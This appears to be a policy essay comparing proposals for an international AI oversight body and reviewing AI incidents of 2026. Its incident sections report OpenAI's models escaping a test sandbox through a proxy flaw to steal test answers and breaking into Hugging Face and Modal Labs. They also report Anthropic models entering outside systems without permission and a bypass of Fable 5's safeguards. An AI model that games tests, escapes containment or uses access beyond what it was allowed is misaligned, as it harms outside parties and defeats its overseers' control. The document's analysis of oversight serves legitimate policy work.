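Laws are public, so the body's staff could find out from American statutes and executive orders whether companies must report incidents. To check whether companies obeyed, they would use data from the firms that supply computing power and information that leading developers agreed to share, without sending international inspectors into any company.

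Checking a country's laws is easier than checking how well it enforces them, and FATF has found that many governments pass good laws but enforce them badly. Data from a cloud provider could show that a developer had run an unusually large computing job, but not whether it had tested the resulting model honestly. If the developer owned its data centres, the data would also come from the developer itself.

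Trager's plan could penalize a listed country more heavily than FATF does, since FATF's penalty works mainly by making banks cautious. The Netherlands could withhold chipmaking machines from the country, South Korea could withhold memory chips, and Germany could withhold optical equipment.

Wagman, who chaired FATF's risk group, proposes that experts from the public and private sectors assess companies as well as states. The experts would judge real-world results, because rules about technical processes would be out of date within months. Wagman wants a broad coalition such as the G20 to run the system and to offer market access as a reward for compliance.

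A later article, *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026), proposes a narrower agreement between the United States and China. They would agree in advance on warning signs that would require developers to slow down or pause. These could include a rapid rise in the share of AI research done by AI alone, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, and sudden jumps in computing use. Outsiders might notice the jumps in computing use, but someone would have to look inside the company to detect the other two signs, and the rival government would have to believe that person's report.

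### Technology in exchange for rules

In May 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company would support a US-led body with China as a member. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that Lehane suggested building it by linking the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the government, with similar institutes abroad. AI executives discussed a standards forum with heads of government at the G7 summit in June, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026).

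Sam Altman proposed a US-led international forum on AI in the Financial Times in July. Government representatives, independent experts and others would use it to agree on standards and analyse what models can do. Countries and companies that followed the rules would get access to the technology. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) calls enforcement the open question, since outsiders see little of what happens in a data centre.

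The exchange resembles the IAEA's original offer of supplies in return for inspection, which few countries took up because they could buy elsewhere. Altman's forum could have the same trouble, because a country that lost access to American models could turn to Chinese ones. *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes the rapid spread of cheap Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

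OpenAI has also been unclear about China's place. Two months after proposing Chinese membership, Lehane (2026) described a global approach "built on democratic values" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. China would be unlikely to join a body on those terms.

### An agency that begins with a coalition

Chesterman and Hall, who both served on the UN's advisory body on AI, propose an International Artificial Intelligence Agency in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026). The agency would maintain shared evidence about AI, support common standards for testing and incident reports, and help governments build up their regulators. It would also give governments a trusted place to exchange information about the most serious risks, but it would not license every model.

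Britain, France, India, Japan, Singapore and other willing states could start the agency, together with scientific institutions, civil society groups and companies. Chesterman and Hall consider the United States and China indispensable in the long run but would not delay the launch for them. Governments could join at little risk because the agency would have no right to inspect them, but for the same reason it could do little about a company that lied.

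Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI governance, proposes a more powerful agency that builds on national rules. Governments would first regulate the largest training runs at home, and the agency would then monitor and certify their regulatory systems. A further agreement would keep advanced chips from countries without certified rules. Chips would thus serve the same purpose as nuclear supplies did in the 1950s, though far fewer countries can make advanced chips.

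### Inspectors and bans

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, who worked with Uppsala University's arms-control database, prefer a treaty with its own inspectorate. They take the OPCW as their model, especially for how it works with industry. A permanent network, like the CTBTO's, would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and other sites when something looked wrong or a government requested an inspection.

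The proposal's most original idea is that an unusual pattern of computing would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no state would have to accuse another. No government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty. An automatic trigger would remove a real obstacle, but it would have to be very accurate. If the network tested 1,000 data centres every week and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, false alarms alone would cause about 52 challenge inspections a year. A government could still turn the inspectors away, as North Korea did in 1993.

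Andersson Sundén and colleagues base their case for an international inspectorate on 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. In treaties with more parties, an institution supplied the inspectors 47.4 per cent of the time, and the parties did so themselves slightly more than half the time. An agreement between the United States and China alone would probably look more like Choussat and Khoja's plan, in which each country's inspectors work inside the other's AI companies.

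The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) describes an international body that would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict some research. The institute's draft agreement limits training runs to 10²⁴ operations, which is so low that the body would have to find sites too small for satellites to pick out. Research would be even harder to police, because a few people can do some of it with very little equipment. Scher acknowledges that dangerous AI work is difficult to tell from harmless work.

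| Proposal | Members | What it would check | Who would enter AI companies | What would follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager | Willing countries | National laws and regulators | No international inspectors | Loss of trade in AI technology |
| Wagman | A coalition such as the G20 | Results at companies and in states | Not settled | Rising costs and lost market access |
| OpenAI | US-led, perhaps with China | Models' capabilities and risks | Not settled | Loss of access to the technology |
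| Chesterman and Hall | A coalition, later more states | Shared tests and incident reports | No inspectors proposed | Not settled |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Parties to a treaty | Computing activity and sites | International inspectors | Not settled |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | A coalition led by the US and China | Training runs and research | Monitors under the agreement | Enforcement of the ban |
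| Choussat and Khoja | The US and China | All of a company's AI work | Each other's inspectors | Possible sabotage by the other side |

### Speed and cost

Trager thinks the standards body could exist within months. It could plausibly be founded that quickly, since FATF began with a short paragraph in a G7 declaration, but evaluating countries would take longer. On FATF's timetable, the new body would need just over a year to finish its first evaluation. It would have to work faster, perhaps by first publishing a quick check of each country's laws.

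Most of the plans are vague about money. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors. Paying 100 AI inspectors $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, compared with at most $13 million at IAEA and OPCW rates. An AI body could hire less experienced people, but they would have to inspect the work of the companies' most senior engineers.

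A compulsory levy on AI companies could easily raise $50 million, since the PCAOB collects more than five times as much from listed companies. Government contributions would be less secure, as the CTBTO's frozen budget suggests. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also warn against copying the OPCW's seven-year limit on employment, which forces experienced staff to leave.

### The national regulators underneath

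An international body that grades governments needs national regulators to assess, and the United States is still deciding what kind of regulator it wants. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Amodei, who runs OpenAI's major competitor Anthropic, proposes one like the Federal Aviation Administration. Every model above a compute threshold would be tested for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Either a public agency or private firms could run the tests, and the government would license and inspect the private firms, much as the PCAOB inspects auditors.

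In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. It compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Coordination with China comes last in its plan, after coordination among companies in democratic countries. The legislation outlined in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) would legally require such evaluators. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams) reports that the legislation might also impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help to build its successor.

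Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, prefers a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The industry funds FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), AI companies would at first share new models with the body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and Hassabis hoped it would be working by the end of 2026. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reports that the body could coordinate a slowdown if it found a major risk. Within days of his proposal, the White House was reviewing a similar plan that the Treasury Secretary had helped to develop (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*).

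Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says the main difference between the two is that Amodei's agency would have the power from its first day to stop a release. This would also make the agency easier for foreigners to assess, because they could read the legal power in the statute and see when the agency had used it. Under a voluntary scheme, they would have to judge how companies behaved.

OpenAI has also published a national framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the framework gives far more detail on how federal law should override state law than on how to measure danger or who would assess it.

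The United States so far has few requirements for independent checks on frontier AI. According to Lehane, three states (California, New York and Illinois) have safety laws for frontier AI, and only Illinois requires independent checks. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The accord has no legal force, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets no single testing method and appoints no common auditor, so each company's evaluator could apply a different standard.

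### What exists in late 2026

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the General Assembly resolution under which it was held. Every country has a seat at the Dialogue. A new International Scientific Panel on AI presented a preliminary report. The panel can collect and explain evidence that others publish, but it cannot require a company to hand anything over. The Dialogue cannot judge whether a government has kept a promise.

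The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as it is now called, has linked national AI institutes since 2024. Its members are developing shared ways to test models. The network is the closest thing AI has to the seismologists who prepared for the test ban, but each institute answers to its own government. Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA*, a column by a former G20 negotiator, says the American institute has shifted under Trump from safety towards national security and competition.

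China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026, with 38 countries. Its stated purpose is to help developing countries build and use AI. According to a version of the same column in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, all the founding members are partners in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas investment programme, and the organisation will also handle infrastructure investment and technology transfer. The column adds that the US State Department was preparing to press allies to take sides. If an American forum and a Chinese organisation each certified their own members, neither certificate would reassure the other side.

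None of these organisations can enter a data centre, demand a company's records or find a country in breach of a rule.

### Objections to copying the IAEA

Wagman considers nuclear arms control the wrong model because governments ran the weapons programmes at identifiable sites, whereas private companies develop AI on commercial equipment around the world. Private ownership alone is not a serious obstacle. The OPCW has inspected thousands of chemical plants, most of them commercial, because governments that joined the treaty had to make their companies admit its inspectors. The equipment's range of uses is a bigger problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the same chips can train a medical model or one that makes cyberweapons.

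Inspectors also need a rule to apply, and governments have not agreed on one for AI. From the start, the IAEA had a narrow rule that supplied material must not be used for weapons. Supporters of an early agency can answer that the agency would help write the rules, as the bodies proposed by Trager and Altman are meant to do. That is a good reason to found a standards body, but a weak reason to recruit inspectors now. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes a numerical rule, but governments would find it much harder to accept than a general promise of safety.

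Chatham House argues that neither leading power can currently accept an enforceable agreement. The United States sees no reason to restrain its industry through a treaty when it could regulate at home, and China cannot let third parties see confidential model weights and training methods. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Lagardien, 2026, *China can reel in the runaway world and rogue behaviour of AI*). China's foreign ministry responded by defending global governance, but China has not offered to admit inspectors.

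Other countries could start an international AI body without the United States and China. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (LaForge and Orr, 2026) suggests that India, Japan, Brazil, the EU and others make access to their combined markets depend on safety tests and independent audits. More than 30 political leaders have backed a call for an international AI agency. Trager expects the United States and China to join a standards body if their trading partners do, and his design avoids China's main objection by leaving model weights out of its scope.

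China has made concessions for market access before, when it let American inspectors see its auditors' files to keep its companies listed on the New York exchanges. But a ban on sales would not affect a model that a company or an army used only internally. Withholding chipmaking equipment could affect such a model, but the countries that make the equipment depend on American technology and military protection, so they could put pressure on a small state far more safely than on the United States.

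Critics also fear that the companies will write the rules to suit themselves. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* describes the plans from Amodei, Hassabis and Altman as parts of a single regime with "no treaty, no charter, and no vote". Any regulator will need the companies' expertise, so it is more practical to limit their control than to exclude them. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) would include governments and civil society in setting the standards and make those standards binding. The old peer reviews of American audit firms show how lenient industry-run checks can be. A body modelled on FINRA would need protections like the PCAOB's, including its own inspectors and a compulsory fee, particularly if AI companies could otherwise withdraw their money or models over findings they disliked.

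Rules for AI may also become outdated before inspectors learn to apply them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months, while the inspection rules of the chemical weapons treaty have largely lasted since 1997. The chemical treaty offers a partial solution, because its ban covers more than the chemicals it lists. An AI agreement could similarly define the dangers to prevent in its text and let a technical committee revise the tests and thresholds. Governments would then have to accept obligations that could grow after they had signed. India and others resisted such obligations when they negotiated the IAEA's Statute.

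## Could an AI body be founded before a major failure?

In July 2026 the law scholar Simon Chesterman, writing with Hall, urged governments to start building an international AI agency without waiting for a catastrophe. In October Chesterman wrote in a review essay that it is a "harsh truth" that major change in global institutions requires a crisis. These views are compatible, because the July article is about what governments should do and the October essay is about what they usually do. But the two views lead to different plans, and other people would either prepare now for a crisis or put off making rules.

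### Found it, prepare for it, or wait

Chesterman and Hall argue mainly that AI improves faster than legislators can pass laws or regulators can hire staff, so an agency that starts after a disaster will be far behind. They also expect public concern about AI to fade unless governments use it to build something lasting. The national AI safety institutes launched in 2023, before any disaster, give their argument some support. When the US government needed to judge the safeguards on a new model in June 2026, it already had an institute that could test them. But governments can easily redirect a new body. Chesterman notes that the British and American institutes both had new names within two years, and that many people who attended the 2025 AI summit compared it to a trade show.

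Chesterman argues that institutions need a crisis, citing the League of Nations, which followed the First World War, and the United Nations, which followed the Second. At a UN summit in 2024, with no AI crisis to respond to, governments did not want to create or fund an ambitious AI institution. But the League and the UN were meant to reorder world politics, and an AI inspectorate would be a far smaller undertaking. Argentina and Brazil opened their nuclear plants to a joint agency without an accident prompting them, and Chesterman accepts that governments also acted quickly to protect the ozone layer. The claim is more convincing as a forecast that the United States and China will not admit inspectors to their AI companies without a crisis than as a rule for all international bodies.

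In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) accept that forecast and suggest what governments can do in the meantime. Treaties would be drafted in modules that governments could adopt quickly, with agreed "red lines" already in the text. National AI institutes would get legal powers for emergencies, along with conditions that trigger them. Engineers would prepare ways to shut down or repair a dangerous model, and diplomats would set up back channels.

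Their best evidence comes from the financial crisis of 2007–08. Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 already existed, how the crisis spread was well understood, and all the major economies were suffering at once. Governments turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board and tightened the rules on bank capital. Poorer countries had little say in those rules, which is a reason for smaller states to prepare too. The WannaCry computer attack of 2017 hit more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and led Britain to reorganise its emergency response, but it changed little internationally because no international institution had authority over such attacks.

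People who favor waiting fear that early rules will lock in the wrong requirements. Chesterman gives the example of a 1984 American computer crime law that, taken literally, threatened people with prison for sharing a password with their spouse. AI policy could repeat the mistake by tying duties to a measure, such as training compute, that soon stops being a good indicator of danger.

Early rules may also protect the companies that help to write them. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a blog article, argues that the largest AI companies favour safety rules they already meet, because smaller rivals would have to pay to meet them. It reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has made a similar accusation.

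Ferguson's objection concerns American rules and applies only indirectly to an international body. It is strongest against a body that licenses models and weak against one that records incidents, since a public register sets no rules for building AI.

### What the failures of 2026 led to

The events of 2026 test whether smaller failures can produce institutions. American policy had begun to change before those failures happened. In May the Commerce Department agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 2 June President Trump issued an order on voluntary testing before release. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that the order rules out compulsory licences and that David Sacks, an outside adviser, secured a shorter testing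 period of 30 days. Chesterman connects the shift to worries about cybersecurity after Anthropic released its Claude Mythos Preview model. Officials were therefore reacting to what the model could do, before it had caused a disaster.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that on 12 June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to any foreigner, including its own foreign staff. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Associated Press's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the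 controls the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced AI.

The government lifted the export controls on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models could find the same flaws and that a new filter blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic had an interest in making the problem look small. Outsiders could not compare Anthropic's account with the government's reasons because the order was secret, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

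OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI (2026) explains that the models were trying to steal the answers to a test of their hacking ability. The test system had no direct internet connection but could fetch software through an intermediary, and the models found a previously unknown flaw in that intermediary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the models also broke into a second company, Modal Labs, and that Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

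Some politicians responded at once. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, demanded mandatory safety tests and incident reporting, as well as international cooperation, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Admits Its AI Model Hacked Hugging Face During a Security Test*. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called the models' behaviour "a warning shot to us all".

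On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Senior executives were among the signatories, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduces a count in which 546 of the signatures came from Anthropic, nearly a tenth of its staff, and 350 from OpenAI, about 3 per cent of its staff.

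The letter warns of AI that automates AI research and does not mention the break-in a few weeks earlier. Anthropic cited its own research from June to explain its support. The letter is therefore better evidence of foresight than of a reaction to accidents, although one OpenAI employee who signed it said recent events had shown a need for more safety work.

In August the White House and the leading companies agreed on a voluntary framework for government reviews of new models. The administration decided not to publish it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

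Under the accord that Trump and six executives signed on 29 September, each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and report the results to a committee of its board. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes that the text does not specify who chooses the auditors. According to AI Central, every signatory already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it.

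On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, said that voluntary promises were not enough. They proposed an international body that would set standards for containing models with strong hacking abilities and keep a register of serious incidents that should eventually become public (Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026).

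| Event in 2026 | What had followed by early December |
|---|---|
| Bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, June | Export controls for 18 days, then a promise by Anthropic to give officials earlier access to new models |
| Break-out of OpenAI's models, July | Tighter controls inside OpenAI and an outside assessment that it commissioned |
| Employees' letter, July | Endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic, but a refusal by Trump to limit AI development |
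| Amodei's September essay calling for a slowdown | Support from Altman and Elon Musk, then an accord that asked for less |
| White House accord, September | No common auditor and no legal force |
| Scientists' call, October | No international body of the kind they wanted |
| Amodei's November essay outlining legislation | Still a proposal |

The failures quickly led to promises but had not led to a new body with legal powers. Existing agencies took the compulsory measures. The Commerce Department used export controls, and the FTC opened an investigation into how AI companies contain their models and disclose incidents. By mid-October the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). This fits Wilkinson and colleagues' finding that crises mostly strengthen existing institutions.

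It is too soon to conclude that small failures cannot lead to the founding of an institution. Congress created the PCAOB almost eight months after Enron's bankruptcy, while less than five months passed between OpenAI's disclosure and early December.

### A reason to regulate or to race

Governments may respond to an AI failure by trying to get further ahead of their rivals. In June American officials treated a weakness in a model's safeguards partly as a question of which nationalities could use the model. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that on the day of the September accord, after months of incidents, Trump said he would never stifle AI and that the United States was "leading by a lot". It also reports that among the executives, Amodei, Altman and Musk wanted time for safety work to catch up, while Jensen Huang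 of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta played down the danger of runaway AI.

The prospects for broad regulation would also depend on the kind of disaster. Wilkinson and colleagues think they would be best after damage to infrastructure or the economy that hit all the major powers equally. A failure that froze American and Chinese banks on the same day would give both governments a reason to cooperate. But if an American model shut down a Chinese power grid, Chinese officials might take it for an attack, and an American explanation that the model had escaped from a test would be hard to believe.

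OpenAI needed five days to trace the July break-in to its own test. Two rival states could do each other a lot of damage in that time. Investigators both sides already trusted could shorten it and make the answer more credible, as the IAEA's experts helped to do after Chernobyl. Governments would find it very hard to assemble such a team during a dispute, which is a strong argument for having one beforehand.

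### If the first failure cannot be undone

Any plan that relies on a crisis assumes that people will still be able to act afterwards. OpenAI was able to deactivate and encrypt the most capable model involved in July because the company still controlled it. Nobody could do that with a model whose weights had been copied to unknown machines, or recall an engineered disease once it had spread.

Even a perfect plan for the aftermath of the first major failure cannot prevent that failure, and it will come too late if the failure is irreversible. Nobody knows how likely that is. Wilkinson and colleagues' scenarios include frozen financial markets, from which countries could probably recover, and the loss of control over an AI system, from which they might not.

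Leaders may act sooner if they believe the first disaster could kill them too. American officials were discussing international control of nuclear weapons before Hiroshima. But the failure of the Baruch Plan showed that governments can share a sense of danger and still not agree on terms.

The possibility of an irreversible failure weakens the case for waiting until a crisis much more than it weakens the case for preparing. Some of the preparations Wilkinson and colleagues recommend, such as shutdown tools and channels for sharing information, could also help stop a first failure from spreading. The treaties in their plan would be useful only after that failure.

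### Starting without a method

A body founded now would have no agreed rule to enforce and few proven ways to check compliance. It could end up existing in name only or, worse, reassure people about models it could not judge.

An AI body could begin with the proposal in the scientists' letter that companies keep the most capable models physically disconnected from outside networks at first. Like the IAEA's first rules on small reactors, this rule is narrow enough to check. An inspector can examine cables and network equipment without measuring how capable the model is. The rule would also have forbidden the link through which OpenAI's models escaped. It would not make a model safe once customers were using it online, and inspectors could apply it only at test sites they knew about.

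The body could then develop methods as part of its early work. The seismologists who prepared for the nuclear test ban had earthquakes to practise on every day, and a register of incidents would give AI investigators real cases. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic has already disclosed four cases of its models entering outside systems without permission, and that Meta has disclosed a testing incident. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how its models had behaved in July. A permanent body could investigate every serious incident in this way and publish what it learned about the methods.

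The comparison with seismology is limited because Norway could record Soviet explosions without Soviet permission, while most of the evidence about an AI incident sits on a company's own servers. If reporting were voluntary, the body would learn little beyond the incidents that companies chose to reveal or that victims noticed. Founding it before the methods were ready would be worthwhile if its members required companies to hand over logs.

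### Four years from agreement to inspection

The OPCW made its first inspections about four years after governments signed its treaty. If governments agreed on an AI inspectorate today and took as long, its inspectors would start work around December 2030.

AI could change a great deal in that time. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the working time of a skilled person, that it completes successfully half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Over a lag of L years, they would grow by a factor of

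2^(12L/3.6).

Four years is 48 months, or about 13 doublings, so the factor is roughly 10,000. The table applies the same arithmetic to the lags of earlier bodies. It is an illustration, not a forecast, because nobody knows how long the trend will last.

| Lag | Bodies that took about this long | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | PCAOB, ICAO audits | 3.3 | 10 times |
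| 4 years | OPCW | 13.3 | 10,000 times |
| 6 years | IAEA | 20 | 1 million times |

METR found that public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours. Ten times that is about seven working weeks, and 10,000 times is well over a century of one person's work. Even if the doubling time rose to seven months, the length of tasks models can manage would still grow more than 100-fold in four years. The length of software tasks a model can do does not measure danger directly, and danger does not rise in proportion to it. But inspectors using tests written four years earlier would be examining systems very different from those the tests were written for.

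The arithmetic supports founding the organisation early and keeping its technical rules easy to change. If having a draft treaty, trained inspectors and tested equipment ready cut the lag from four years to one, growth during the wait would fall from a factor of 10,000 to a factor of ten. Waiting for a crisis adds to the delay both the time before the crisis and the time needed to reach agreement afterwards, which was about five years for chemical weapons.

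### When early action pays

Founding a body early is worthwhile if the damage it can be expected to prevent exceeds what it costs, including the cost of bad rules:

p × r × D > C + B.

Here p is the probability of a major failure during the years gained by starting early, D is the damage it would do, and r is the share of the expected damage that the body would prevent. C is the cost of running the body in those years, and B is the expected loss from rules that turn out to be wrong, such as delays to useful products.

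Suppose that starting early gains four years, that the chance of a major failure in that time is 2 per cent, and that such a failure would do $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is then $20 billion. These figures are invented, as are the others in the table, except for the cost of the register, which is enough to pay 100 experts $500,000 each a year.

| | Incident register and shared tests | Inspectorate that can block models |
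|---|---|---|
| Share of damage prevented (r) | 2% | 20% |
| Damage prevented | $0.4 billion | $4 billion |
| Cost of the body (C) | $0.2 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Cost of bad rules (B) | 0 | $5 billion |
| Net result | Gain of $0.2 billion | Loss of $1.4 billion |

The register just pays for itself, while the inspectorate loses money. If the chance of failure is 5 per cent, the register produces a net gain of $0.8 billion and the inspectorate $4.6 billion. The inspectorate breaks even at 2.7 per cent, so two people who put the risk at 2 and 4 per cent would disagree about whether it is worthwhile, even if they agreed on everything else.

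The inspectorate's running costs hardly affect the estimate. Doubling them lowers it by $0.4 billion, whereas doubling the cost of bad rules lowers it by $5 billion. The dispute is therefore mostly about the likelihood and size of a disaster, how much a body could do about it, and how harmful its mistakes would be.

If r is positive, an irreversible catastrophe makes D so large that almost any body seems worth founding. But r could be negative if a certificate led companies to trust a dangerous model, or if rules drove developers to a country with weaker security. A larger D would then make the body look worse.

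Governments can also use the formula to decide whether to wait. Suppose another year of research would cut the expected cost of the inspectorate's bad rules from $5 billion to $3 billion. Waiting would save $2 billion but leave the world without inspectors for that year. If the chance of failure is 2 per cent over four years, or about 0.5 per cent a year, the lost protection is worth $1 billion, and waiting is better. If the chance is 5 per cent over four years, the lost protection is worth $2.5 billion, and governments should start now. They could also reduce the expected cost of bad rules without waiting, by letting each rule expire after two years unless they renewed it.
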